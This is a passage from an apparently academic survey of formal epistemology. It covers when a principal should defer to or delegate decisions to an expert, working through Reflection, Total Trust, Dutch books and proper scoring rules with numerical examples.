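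There is another way to state New Reflection, which Dorst and colleagues take from Robert Stalnaker. Let the informed expert be the expert as it would be if someone told it that it was the expert. In symbols, if the expert's credences in world w are P_w, then the informed expert's are

P̂_w(q) = P_w(q | P = P_w).

New Reflection is equivalent to Reflection towards the informed expert, which says that π(q | P̂ = ρ) = ρ(q). The informed expert is certain of its own credences, and satisfying Reflection towards such an expert is equivalent to valuing it. A principal who satisfies New Reflection would therefore be happy for the drilling firm to tell the better geologist "you are the better judge" and let them decide about the well. But the firm will use the figures the geologists have already written down.

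### An expert who always backs the wrong world

Dorst and colleagues use an example to show that this difference can be as large as the one between a good adviser and an anti-expert. The principal is again evenly split between worlds a and b, so π = (0.5, 0.5).

| Actual world | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.2 |

New Reflection holds here. If the principal learned that the expert's credences were those in the first row, she would become certain of a. An expert with those credences would also become certain of a if it learned that it had them. The same is true of b and the second row.

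Yet the anti-expert picks the losing side of an even bet in both worlds. At stakes of 1, delegating that bet is worth −1 to the principal, while taking either side herself has an expected value of 0. She can't blame this on the expert lacking information, since neither of them has evidence that rules out a or b.

New Reflection would still hold with almost any other numbers in the table. As long as the two rows differ and the expert never rules out the actual world, the principal and the expert would each know which world is actual once they learned the row. New Reflection constrains only what the expert would think after learning that it was the expert, but the expert bets according to the opinions it has before learning that.

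Another proposed replacement for Reflection says that your credence in a proposition should equal your estimate of the expert's credence in it. Dorst and colleagues cite Ismael's *Raid Dissolving the Big Bad Bug* (2008), among others, for this idea. Ismael argues that Lewis's problem arises from the false assumption that using information about chance requires conditioning on a theory of chance. Matching estimates avoids the contradiction, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for valuing an expert. It is not sufficient because the anti-expert also passes this test, since the principal's estimate of its credence in a is 0.5, the same as her own credence. It is not necessary because the expert whose credence in a was 0.8 in world a and 0.1 in world b was worth delegating to, even though the principal's estimate of its credence in a was 0.45 and her own credence was 0.5.

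New Reflection, by contrast, is necessary. Suppose the principal violates it in Bob's case: her credence in water, given that Bob is the better judge, is 0.6, but New Reflection requires 0.75. Consider a bet that wins 30 if there is water and loses 70 if the site is dry, but is cancelled if Carol is the better judge.

- By Bob's figures, the bet has a 0.8 probability of being on, and its expected value is 0.8 × (0.75 × 30 − 0.25 × 70) = 4. If he is the better judge, the firm will accept the bet.
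- If the principal thinks Bob and Carol are equally likely to be the better judge, she expects the delegated choice to be worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 70) = −5. She could have had 0 by refusing the bet.

The same construction works for any violation of New Reflection if the stakes are set between the principal's conditional credence and the expert's. A principal can therefore use New Reflection to rule out experts. If she would not follow an expert even after it had taken its own expertise into account, she should not give it general power to decide for her.

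The anti-expert is also a weaker objection to New Reflection when the principle is applied to chance, as Hall and Lewis intended. Dorst and colleagues accept that the correct Humean theory of chance might make a frame like the anti-expert's impossible, in which case New Reflection and that theory together could still give a satisfactory account of deference to chance. But they point out that the frame is possible if P stands for a fool's credences. A principal who is choosing a person to decide for her can't rely on a theory of chance to exclude fools. She needs a condition on the opinions the expert will actually use, which Total Trust later supplied.

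## Total trust and the preference for delegating, 2020 to 2021

Reflection concerns the opinions the expert will act on, but no principal can satisfy it if the expert might be modest. *Evidence* (Dorst 2020) proposed a condition that concerns the same opinions but allows for modesty. Under this condition, the principal learns only that the expert's credence in a proposition is at least some number t, not its exact value.

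Dorst was writing about evidence, so his expert is whatever set of credences your evidence supports. He wanted to explain why you should become less confident when an equally capable colleague with the same evidence is less confident than you. If you were certain what the evidence supported, you could attribute your colleague's opinion to a mistake and ignore it. So you must be unsure what the evidence supports, which makes the expert modest. But your opinions about what the evidence supports must also affect your opinion on the question itself, or the disagreement would give you no reason to change it.

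### Why "at least" survives modesty

In Dorst's simplest example, the expert is either you or Imani. Imani is certain that she is the expert, and your credence that she is the expert is 0.5. If you learn that the expert's credence in Imani being the expert is 0.5, you can tell that you are the expert. Your credence that Imani is the expert should then fall to 0, but Reflection requires it to stay at 0.5.

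Suppose you learn only that the expert's credence is at least 0.5. That is true of both of you, so your credence stays at 0.5. If you learn that it is at least 0.6, the expert must be Imani, and your credence rises to 1. In both cases, your credence is at least the number you learned.

An expert's exact credence in a proposition may be evidence against it if the credence is lower than you expected. Learning that the credence is at least t only rules out low values, and Dorst argues that this can never be evidence against the proposition if the expert's credences track the truth at all. Suppose that learning that the expert's credence in rain was at least 0.7 made you less confident of rain. Your present credence is an average of the credences you would have after learning this and after learning that the expert's was below 0.7. So learning that it was below 0.7 would have to make you more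 confident of rain, which means you would be treating the expert's confidence in rain as evidence against rain.

The same reasoning applies to the expert. If its credence in rain is at least 0.7 and it learns that the expert's credence is at least 0.7, it has no reason to become less confident. Since you should respond to this information as the expert would, your credence should be at least 0.7 too. This gives Simple Trust:

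π(q | P(q) ≥ t) ≥ t.

The anti-expert satisfies New Reflection but fails this test. If the principal learned that its credence in a was at least 0.8, she would be certain that b was the actual world.

Simple Trust also fits how people usually report their confidence. Someone who is "fairly confident" of rain and then becomes more confident is still fairly confident, so the phrase sets a lower limit on her confidence. A principal who hears that the expert is fairly confident should be at least fairly confident herself.

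The principle also sets an upper limit, because it applies to "not q" as well as to q. If the principal learns that the expert's credence in q is at most t, hers should be at most t. Together, the two versions don't imply Reflection. In Imani's case, learning "at least 0.5" leaves your credence at 0.5 and learning "at most 0.5" lowers it to 0, so each version holds. Learning both also lowers it to 0, but Reflection requires it to match the expert's credence of 0.5.

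A principal who satisfies Simple Trust has to keep her opinions in line with what she thinks the expert's opinions are, even if she learns nothing new. If she is 90% confident that the expert is at least 90% confident of rain, her own credence in rain must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

### From Simple Trust to Trust

A principal can satisfy Simple Trust and still be wrong to delegate. Suppose she is again unsure whether Bob or Carol is the better judge of a drilling site, but their figures are now as follows.

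| | Bob is better, water | Bob is better, dry | Carol is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's credences | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Carol's credences | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Principal's credences | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The principal satisfies Simple Trust for every proposition in the table. For example, if she learned that the better judge's credence in the second column was at least 0.4, she would know that Bob was the better judge, and her own credence in that column would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

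But the principal disagrees with both geologists about how likely water is if Bob is the better judge. They each put it at 50%, while she puts it at 60%. If the better judge were offered a bet that wins 10 if the site is dry, loses 8 if there is water, and is cancelled if Carol is the better judge, either geologist would accept, because Bob expects to gain 0.8 and Carol expects to gain 0.2. The principal expects to lose 0.4, because 0.2 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = −0.4.

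Dorst's full principle, Trust, covers conditional credences as well:

π(q | p and P(q | p) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Under Trust, if the principal learns p and learns that the expert's credence in q given p is at least t, her own credence in q should be at least t. Let p be the proposition that Bob is the better judge, and q the proposition that the site is dry. Both geologists have a credence of 0.5 in q given p, but the principal's is 0.4, so she violates Trust.

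Dorst proved that anyone who values an expert satisfies Trust. He also proved the converse for models in which all the candidates for expert start from the same credences and condition on their evidence, so they differ only in their evidence. He arrived at Trust through puzzles about self-doubt, and only later discovered that the economist Geanakoplos had identified the same class of models in 1989 while studying when information is valuable. Dorst took this agreement as support for Trust, and conjectured that Trust and valuing an expert are equivalent in general.

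The general case matters for delegation because two advisers can disagree about what the same evidence shows. Dorst and colleagues later pointed out that if the expert is "the smartest person in the room", it is wrong to assume that all the candidates began with the same credences.

### The counterexample

The conjecture is false. Two of Dorst's co-authors, Branden Fitelson and Brooke Husic, located a counterexample with three worlds using computational methods.

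| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's credences in world 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 6.90 |
| Expert's credences in world 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Expert's credences in world 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Principal's credences | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.27 | −0.26 |
| What the option pays | 29 | −3 | −13 | |

The only choice is to take the option or decline it for 0. The expert takes it in all three worlds. The principal expects it to lose 0.26, because 0.17 × 29 − 0.56 × 3 − 0.27 × 13 = −0.26. She expects to do better by declining it herself, so she does not value the expert.

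Yet she satisfies Trust. Her credence in world 1 comes closest to violating it. The expert's credence in that world is always at least 0.15, and hers is 0.17. If she learned that the expert's credence was at least 0.3, she could rule out world 2, and her own would rise to 0.17/0.44, or about 0.39. Her conditional credences also satisfy Trust. Given that the actual world is 1 or 3, the experts in those two worlds have credences of 0.5 and 0.33 in world 1, and hers is between them at 0.39.

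Her credences are all in line with the expert's when she considers one proposition at a time, even conditionally. The disagreement appears only when each of the three worlds has a different payoff. A principal who compared an adviser's probabilities with her own one proposition at a time could therefore miss the problem.

### Total Trust

Dorst and colleagues repaired the principle by replacing credences in propositions with estimates of quantities. Let X be any quantity that has a value in each world, such as the amount of rain or the payoff of an option. Write E(X) for the expert's estimate of X, whatever that turns out to be. The principal satisfies Total Trust if, for every quantity X and every number t that she might learn the estimate reaches,

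Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If she learns that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, her own should be at least t. Simple Trust is the special case in which X is 1 if some proposition is true and 0 if it is false, because an estimate of X is then a credence in the proposition.

The principal in the counterexample violates Total Trust. The expert's estimate of the option's payoff is at least 0.3 in every world, so learning this would leave the principal's own estimate at −0.26.

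Dorst and colleagues also give an example in which Total Trust holds but Reflection fails. In it, the principal assigns probability 1/2 to each of two worlds, a and b.

| Actual world | Expert's credence in a | Expert's credence in b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Reflection fails because the expert is modest. The check for Total Trust starts with a quantity that is 100 in a and 0 in b. The expert estimates it at 90 in a and 20 in b, and the principal estimates it at 50.

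- If t is 20 or less, learning that the expert's estimate is at least t tells her nothing. Her estimate stays at 50, which is above t.
- If t is above 20 but no higher than 90, she learns that a is actual. Her estimate rises to 100.
- If t is above 90, she can never learn that the expert's estimate is that high, so the principle requires nothing.

The same argument works for every other quantity in this frame. The expert always puts more weight on the actual world than the principal does, so its lowest estimate is never above hers. If she learns that the expert's estimate is higher than its lowest one, she can tell which world is actual, and the true value is at least as high as the expert's estimate.

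Whether a principal totally trusts this expert also depends on her own credences. The argument works if her credence in a is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, but not if it is 0.95. Suppose a bet wins 12 in b and loses 1 in a. The expert accepts the bet in both worlds, because even in a it expects to gain 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.3. A principal with a credence of 0.95 in a expects to lose 0.35, so she should make the decision herself.

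### Why Total Trust is equivalent to valuing

The central theorem in *Deference Done Better* is that a principal values an expert if and only if she totally trusts it.

First suppose that she violates Total Trust. Then for some quantity X and some number t, if she learned that the expert's estimate of X was at least t, her own estimate would be some number r below t. Suppose the expert chooses between X and a fixed payment. The payment is just below t, close enough to exceed both r and any estimate below t that the expert might have.

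- If the expert's estimate of X is at least t, it chooses X. The principal expects only r from this, which is less than the payment.
- If the expert's estimate is below t, it chooses the payment.

On average, then, she expects less from delegating than the payment she could have taken herself. She does not value the expert.

The other direction is easy when there are only two options, X and Y, and the expert is never indifferent between them. Let the quantity be X − Y, the amount by which X turns out better. The expert chooses X when its estimate of this quantity is above 0. If the principal totally trusts the expert and learns that it chose X, she will expect X to be at least as good as Y, and likewise if it chose Y. She therefore expects to lose nothing by delegating the choice.

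With three options, you may delegate a choice and then disagree with it once you learn what it was. Suppose either you or Imani is the expert, and someone who knows which will carry out the expert's choice. The options are a bet that wins 1 if Imani is the expert and loses 1 if you are, the reverse bet, and a sure payment of 0.1. Imani would bet on herself. You think each of you is equally likely to be the expert, so you would take the payment. If you learned that the expert had chosen the payment, you could infer that you were the expert, and you would wish you had bet on yourself. Delegating is still worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 to you, compared with 0.1 for the best option you could pick now.

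The general proof can't rely on the principal agreeing with each choice, so it considers how much better an option would be than delegating. Let S be the payoff from delegating, which in each world is the payoff of the option the expert chooses there. Assume for now that the expert has a single favourite option in each world, and ignore any world the principal has ruled out. Suppose the principal totally trusts the expert, but some option O looks better to her than delegating, so Eπ(O − S) > 0.

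1. In at least one world, the expert also estimates that O would be better than delegating. Otherwise the principal would know that the expert's estimate of O − S was at most 0, and by Total Trust hers would be at most 0 as well.
2. Go through every option and every world, and find the largest amount by which the expert ever expects an option to beat delegating. Call this amount m and the option O*. By step 1, m is greater than 0.
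3. In any world where the expert's estimate of O* − S is m, O* must be the expert's favourite. If it preferred another option, it would expect that option to beat delegating by more than m. The expert therefore chooses O* in all these worlds, so the actual value of O* − S there is 0.
4. If the principal learned that the expert's estimate of O* − S was at least m, her own estimate would be 0. This is less than m, which contradicts Total Trust.

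A modest expert can expect its own favourite option to beat delegating to the expert, because it thinks the expert may be someone with different opinions. In world a, the anti-expert bets on b. It is 80% confident that b is actual, and in b the expert would bet on a and lose. It therefore expects betting on b to beat delegating by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. But delegating in world a results in the same bet on b, so the actual difference is 0.

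The definition of valuing requires delegation to be worthwhile however the expert breaks ties, which makes the full proof much longer. Dorst and colleagues handle ties by adding a small bonus to each option the expert picks, which applies only where the expert has the credences that led to that pick. They show that these bonuses can make each pick the expert's unique favourite yet be too small to offset the principal's expected loss.

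The theorem replaces a test involving every possible decision with one involving every possible quantity. That list is still infinite, but the principal no longer has to work out what the expert would choose, only how she would respond to its estimates. Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to a condition on the expected accuracy of those estimates, and also to a condition on the expert's own opinions.

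### Straight cuts

The difference between the principles is easiest to see in a diagram. With three worlds, every possible set of credences is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one world, and points nearer that corner represent higher credence in it. The expert's possible credences are a few points in the triangle, and the principal's credences are another point.

When the principal learns that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, she learns that the expert's point is on a particular side of a straight line. She trusts the expert about that line if, after learning which side the expert is on, she ends up on the same side.

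- Simple Trust covers lines parallel to a side of the triangle. The credence in one world is the same all along such a line.
- Trust adds lines through a corner. Along these lines, the credences in two of the worlds stay in the same proportion.
- Total Trust covers every straight line.

In the counterexample, the option has an expected value of 0 along a line that is not parallel to any side and does not pass through a corner. All three of the expert's points are on one side of this line, and the principal's point is on the other. She already knows that the expert is on the opposite side from her, so learning this doesn't move her point.

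The same idea works with more worlds, although the straight lines become flat surfaces in a space with more dimensions. Every such surface has an equation of the form

ρ(w₁)x₁ + ρ(w₂)x₂ + … + ρ(wₙ)xₙ = t,

where ρ is a set of credences. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the values of a quantity in each world, the left-hand side is the estimate of that quantity under ρ. Every flat cut therefore corresponds to a threshold for some estimate, and trusting the expert about every cut is the same as Total Trust.

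Dorst and colleagues argue that it would be unreasonable to require the principal to trust the expert about curved boundaries too, or about any condition at all, even if the expert were certain of its own credences. Suppose an inspector has opened an oil tank and now knows whether it leaks. If the principal learns that his credence in a leak is either 0 or 1, her own credence should be somewhere in between, because she doesn't know which it is.

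This example suggests a limit on what any such principle can require. A principal who is unsure which of several opinions the expert holds will often have to average them, so she can be expected to share a feature of the expert's opinions only if averaging preserves it. This means the set of credence functions with that feature must be convex, which is to say that it contains every average of its members. The set of credence functions that assign a claim either 0 or 1 is not convex, because averaging 0 and 1 gives a number between them.

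Requiring agreement about every convex set would give Reflection again, since a single point is convex. Total Trust is weaker because it considers only divisions of the space into two sides, and requires the principal to be on the expert's side, whichever that is. Both sides must therefore be convex, which is possible only if the cut is flat. For example, the condition that the expert's credence is between 0.4 and 0.6 is convex, but its negation is not, because 0.3 and 0.7 both fall outside that range while their average, 0.5, falls inside it.

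This argument shows that no reasonable principle about such two-sided divisions is stronger than Total Trust. It does not explain why a principle of deference should take that form, and Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more to say. The question is less pressing for delegation because, by the theorem, any stronger principle would rule out some expert to whom the principal could hand over every decision without expecting to do worse.

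### How the principles compare

In the table, the expert may be modest, and each principle applies to every proposition or quantity. If the expert is certain of its own credences, all five principles are equivalent.

| Principle | Implies | Does not imply | Example that shows this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | All the others | | |
| Total Trust (equivalent to valuing) | Trust, Simple Trust, New Reflection | Reflection | The expert with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 in a |
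| Trust | Simple Trust, New Reflection | Total Trust | The option that pays 29, −3 or −13 |
| Simple Trust | None of the others | Trust, New Reflection | Bob and Carol's credences about the site |
| New Reflection | None of the others | Simple Trust | The anti-expert |

Trust implies New Reflection because it covers credences conditional on the expert being a particular candidate. Suppose Bob's credence in water, given that he is the better judge, is 0.75. When the principal learns that he is the better judge, she also learns that the expert's conditional credence is at least 0.75 and at most 0.75. Both limits follow from what she has learned about Bob, so here she can combine them, and her credence must be exactly 0.75.

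### Dutch books with fixed and changing options

Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, notes that some philosophers find Reflection so implausible that they conclude Dutch book arguments with bets spread over time, such as van Fraassen's, must be flawed. Total Trust allows a more specific diagnosis, because whether the bets can be arranged depends on what the bookmaker is allowed to do.

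In a fixed-option Dutch book, the principal makes one choice today and another tomorrow. She can refuse to bet each time, and tomorrow's options are the same whatever her credences turn out to be. Dorst and colleagues prove that some such book guarantees her a loss if and only if she does not value the credences she will have tomorrow.

A bookmaker could use the counterexample to Trust to construct a Dutch book. Suppose the three possible experts are the three sets of credences an agent might have tomorrow.

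| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet pays | −29.1 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| Tomorrow's bet pays | 29 | −3 | −13 |
| Total | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

She accepts today's bet because she expects to gain 0.16, and tomorrow she will accept the second bet whichever credences she has. Together, the two bets lose her 0.1 in every world. The bookmaker can use the same method for any other failure of valuing. Today he sells her the difference between the option she prefers and the result of leaving the choice until tomorrow, and charges a small fee. Tomorrow he offers her choices that cancel that difference, so overall she loses the fee.

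If she values tomorrow's credences, this can't happen. She expects at least 0 from today's choice, because she could refuse to bet. She also expects at least 0 from tomorrow's choice, because valuing those credences means expecting a choice based on them to be at least as good as refusing. She therefore expects a total of at least 0, which rules out a certain loss.

Dorst and colleagues point out that this result seems to conflict with earlier work by Timothy Williamson, who showed that many people who value their future credences should expect to lose money if a seller always charges the highest price those credences would justify. *Externalism and exploitability* (Das 2022) extended this to sure losses.

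The expert whose credence in a is 0.9 if a is actual and 0.2 if b is actual illustrates both results. Suppose the principal is evenly split between a and b today and will have the expert's credences tomorrow. Tomorrow a seller will offer her a ticket worth 100 if a is actual, at the highest price she is willing to pay. She will pay 90 in a and gain 10, or pay 20 in b and lose 20, so today she expects to lose 5 on the ticket. Today she is also offered a bet that loses 12 in a and wins 17 in b, which she accepts because she expects to gain 2.5. Together, the bet and the ticket lose her 2 in a and 3 in b.

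Dorst and colleagues reply that the seller offers different options in the two worlds. Buying the ticket at 90 gains 10 in a and loses 90 in b, while buying it at 20 gains 80 in a and loses 20 in b. Valuing an expert concerns choices from a single set of options, so it doesn't protect against loss when the options change with the expert's credences. They are inclined to doubt that such a loss shows irrationality, but say the issue needs more discussion.

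The example supports their doubt. If the principal knew how the seller set the price, she would realise that he charges 20 only in world b, where the ticket is worthless, and she would refuse to buy. The seller can exploit her only if she ignores what she could infer from the price.

Das uses his result to question whether Dutch books spread over time can justify any plan for updating beliefs, not to defend Reflection or Total Trust. His argument concerns people whose evidence can include facts about the outside world. *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019) discusses a related limitation. The standard theorem, that only people who update by conditioning are safe from a sure loss, assumes that the different things someone might learn are incompatible. If they are, someone who conditions on what she learns can always tell afterwards which of them she learned, so this source of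 modesty never arises.

Someone deciding whether to delegate can rely on the equivalence between Total Trust and valuing without settling this dispute. But the ticket example shows that a principal may be right to let an expert make any decision with fixed options, and still be wrong to let that expert buy from a seller who can read its credences and set prices to match.

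## What proper scoring rules say about whom to trust, 1989 to 2024

Someone who lets an engineer decide whether a bridge is safe will usually explain that the engineer's opinions are likely to be more accurate than her own. But the definition of valuing an expert concerns only how well decisions turn out, not accuracy. Statisticians and philosophers have worked out exactly how the correctness of the usual explanation depends on the way accuracy is measured.

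### Strict propriety

A scoring rule penalizes a credence for inaccuracy, and the penalty depends on the credence and on whether the proposition is true. Here are three possible rules for a credence of x in rain.

| Rule | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 1 − x | x |
| Brier score | (1 − x)² | x² |
| Logarithmic score | −ln x | −ln(1 − x) |

Suppose the principal's credence in rain is 0.7. She can calculate the penalty she expects for that credence and for any other. If the penalty is the absolute distance between a credence and the truth value (1 for rain, 0 for no rain), she expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for her own credence.

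| Credence in rain | Absolute distance | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.611 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.639 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

If she measures accuracy by absolute distance, she expects a credence of 1 to be more accurate than her own credence of 0.7. If she cared only about this kind of accuracy, she should become certain of rain without any new evidence. Under the other two rules, she expects 0.7 to do best. A rule is strictly proper if, whatever credence function someone has, she expects it to do better than any other under that rule.

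For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If her credence is p, her expected penalty for a credence of x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²,

which is lowest when x = p. No other power of the distance works. If the penalty were the cube of the distance, someone with a credence of 0.7 would expect a credence of about 0.6 to do best.

Philosophers usually require a measure of accuracy to be strictly proper, because otherwise people could think their own credences less accurate than others they could adopt. Strictly proper scoring rules can also be used to pay forecasters for honest reports, as in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021).

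Some philosophers call strict propriety "immodesty", which is unrelated to whether an expert is modest. In world a, the anti-expert's credence in a is 0.2, and it expects that credence to have a Brier penalty of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. But it doesn't know that this credence is the expert's. It expects the expert's credence, whatever that is, to have a penalty of 0.64, because the expert is 0.8 away from the truth in both worlds. The principal, whose credence is split evenly between a and b, expects a penalty of 0.25 for herself and 0.64 for the anti-expert. So she expects the anti-expert to be less accurate than she is, even though she satisfies New Reflection towards it.

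### A score as a collection of bets

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved that every strictly proper scoring rule amounts to a collection of bets. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (Campbell-Moore 2024) gives a simplified proof.

Suppose someone offers the principal nine tickets, priced at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, each of which pays 1 if it rains. If her credence in rain is 0.65, she buys the six cheapest. If it then rains, she will regret not buying the other three, which would have gained her 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. If it stays dry, she will regret buying the six, which cost her 2.1 in total.

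These regrets are already a scoring rule, with a penalty of 0.6 for a credence of 0.65 if it rains and 2.1 if it doesn't. The rule isn't strictly proper, because a credence of 0.62 leads to the same purchases and has the same penalties. To make it strict, suppose there is a ticket at every price t between 0 and 1, and give each price a weight m(t). The weight can represent how often she will have to decide about a ticket at that price, or how much is at stake when she does. The penalty for a credence of x is then

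- if it rains, the integral from x to 1 of (1 − t) × m(t) dt, which adds up the gains she missed;
- if it stays dry, the integral from 0 to x of t × m(t) dt, which adds up the prices she paid for nothing.

If every price has a weight of 2, the integrals are (1 − x)² and x², which is the Brier score. If the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), they are −ln x and −ln(1 − x), which is the logarithmic score. This weight is 4 at a price of 0.5 but about 101 at a price of 0.01, so the logarithmic score puts far more weight on being right about very unlikely events.

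Any rule of this form is strictly proper as long as every range of prices has some weight. Suppose the principal's credence is p and she considers having a credence of x instead. This would change only her choices about tickets priced between x and p. She thinks each of those tickets is worth p, so if she changes her choice about a ticket priced at t, she expects to lose the difference between p and t.

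Campbell-Moore's proof of the converse covers rules that are smooth enough to have slopes, while Schervish's is more general. Let s₁(x) be the penalty for a credence of x if it rains and s₀(x) the penalty if it stays dry. Someone with a credence of t expects the lowest penalty from a credence of t, so at that point the slope of her expected penalty is zero:

t × s₁′(t) + (1 − t) × s₀′(t) = 0.

It follows that s₀′(t)/t equals −s₁′(t)/(1 − t). If m(t) is this common value, the slope of s₀ at t is t × m(t) and the slope of s₁ is −(1 − t) × m(t). Adding up these slopes gives the two integrals. Absolute distance fails this test because its slopes are 1 and −1, which make the two ratios 1/t and 1/(1 − t). These are equal only when t is 0.5, so no single weighting of tickets matches absolute distance.

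The tickets stand for ordinary decisions. The owner of the oil tank could pay 15 to seal it and avoid a loss of 100 if it leaks, which is the same as buying 100 tickets for 0.15 each, where each ticket pays 1 if the tank leaks. Any choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a single proposition has an equivalent ticket price, unless one option is better whether or not the proposition is true.

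In the tank example, Ramsey's curve plots the value of the best available choice against the credence, and it bends only at 0.15. Each scoring rule has a similar curve for the best expected score, and Campbell-Moore shows that m(t) is the rate at which the curve's slope changes at t. For the Brier score, the slope increases at a constant rate of 2. A strictly proper rule is like a decision problem whose curve bends everywhere, so any difference between two credences could matter.

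Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, concludes that the right scoring rule for a person depends on the decisions she expects to face. The choice of rule matters in practice in medicine, where researchers often judge a diagnostic model by the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the model separates sick patients from healthy ones. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports that Hand independently rediscovered Schervish's result and used it to analyse this measure. For a calibrated model, the measure amounts to averaging over decisions with one particular distribution of costs, which the paper calls undesirable.

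### Trust, one ticket at a time

Levinstein, one of Dorst's co-authors, used the tickets to connect accuracy with trust. *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance* (Levinstein 2023) uses this result, which circulated in 2019, to defend a new principle about objective chance called the Trust Principle. The principle allows chances to be modest and is strictly stronger than Hall's amended version of the Principal Principle.

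Dorst and colleagues state the theorem for experts in general. A principal simply trusts an expert about a proposition if and only if, by every strictly proper rule, she expects the expert's credence in it to be at least as accurate as her own. (The theorem also requires the rules to be continuous.)

We can see why from the gain the principal expects when she lets the expert decide about each ticket. Let q be the proposition and c her own credence in it.

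- If the price t is above c, she would decline the ticket, but the expert buys it if its credence is at least t. Her expected gain from delegating is π(P(q) ≥ t) × (π(q | P(q) ≥ t) − t).
- If t is below c, she would buy the ticket, but the expert declines it if its credence is below t. Her expected gain from delegating is π(P(q) < t) × (t − π(q | P(q) < t)).

If she trusts the expert, neither of these gains can be negative. Her expected penalty minus the expert's is the weighted total of the gains over all prices, so it can't be negative either, whatever the weights are.

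If she doesn't simply trust the expert, her expected gain is negative at some price. The expert has only a finite number of possible credences, so a slightly different price would lead to the same purchases, and her expected gain is negative for a range of prices. A strictly proper rule must give some weight to every range, but it can give nearly all its weight to this one. She expects her own credence to be more accurate than the expert's when such a rule measures accuracy.

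Alice, the weather forecaster, passes the test. Your credence in rain before you hear her forecast is 0.4.

| Price of the ticket | When Alice's choice differs from yours | Your expected gain from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | She is certain it will stay dry, and declines | 0.2 × t |
| 0.25 to 0.4 | Her credence is 0 or 0.25, and she declines | 0.6 × (t − 0.167) |
| 0.4 to 0.75 | Her credence is 0.75 or 1, and she buys | 0.4 × (0.75 − t) |
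| 0.75 to 1 | She is certain of rain, and buys | 0.067 × (1 − t) |

No gain in the table is negative. The bet that won 210 dollars or lost 540 is equivalent to 750 tickets that each cost 0.72 dollars and pay one dollar if they win, so delegating it was worth 750 × 0.4 × 0.03 = 9 dollars. You expect a Brier penalty of 0.24 for yourself and about 0.146 for Alice. She is slightly overconfident, so you don't satisfy Reflection towards her, but you expect her to be more accurate than you by every strictly proper scoring rule.

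If she were more overconfident, so that it rained after only 60% of her forecasts of 0.75, your own credence in rain would be about 0.37. Learning that hers was at least 0.75 would raise yours only to 0.67, so Simple Trust would fail. You should then expect to lose money if she decides about tickets priced between 0.67 and 0.75.

By the Brier score, you would still expect Alice to be more accurate, with a penalty of 0.16 against your 0.23, because her better decisions at other prices outweigh these losses. But a rule that gives a weight of 1 to prices between 0.67 and 0.75, and 0.01 to all others, is also strictly proper, and by this rule you would expect yourself to be more accurate than Alice.

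### From credences to estimates

Expecting an expert to be more accurate about every proposition, by every strictly proper scoring rule, guarantees only that the principal satisfies Simple Trust. In the counterexample with the option that pays 29, −3 or −13, the principal satisfies Simple Trust, so by Levinstein's theorem she expects the expert to be at least as accurate as she is about every proposition. She still expects to lose 0.26 by letting the expert decide whether to take the option.

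What she and the expert disagree about is the value of the option, which is a quantity and not a proposition. Scoring rules can cover quantities too. Replace the ticket that pays 1 if it rains with a ticket that pays whatever some quantity X turns out to be. Someone whose estimate of X is x will buy this ticket at any price below x. If the true value is v, she will regret her decision at every price between x and v, because she either paid too much or missed a bargain. Her penalty is the total of these regrets,

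the integral, over all prices t between x and v, of |v − t| × m(t) dt.

With a weight of 2 at every price, this is the squared error, (v − x)².

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 2014 that rules of this form are proper for estimates, meaning that people expect their own estimates to do best. Campbell-Moore proved the converse, that every strictly proper rule for estimates has this form, under some restrictive assumptions. Dorst and colleagues had already reported her result in 2021 and used it to prove that a principal totally trusts an expert about a quantity if and only if she expects the expert's estimate of it to be at least as accurate as her own, whichever strictly proper rule for estimates is used to measure accuracy.

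The argument with tickets carries over. If the price t is above the principal's own estimate, her expected gain from letting the expert decide is

π(E(X) ≥ t) × (Eπ(X | E(X) ≥ t) − t),

and under Total Trust this is never negative. Since Total Trust in every quantity is equivalent to valuing, a principal values an expert if and only if she expects its estimates of all quantities to be at least as accurate as hers, by every strictly proper rule.

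One half of this equivalence has a more direct explanation. Suppose the principal must pick a set of credences and gets more utility the more accurate they are. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper scoring rule, the expert will expect its own credences to be the most accurate, whatever they are, and will pick them. A principal who values the expert must expect this choice to be at least as good as picking her own credences.

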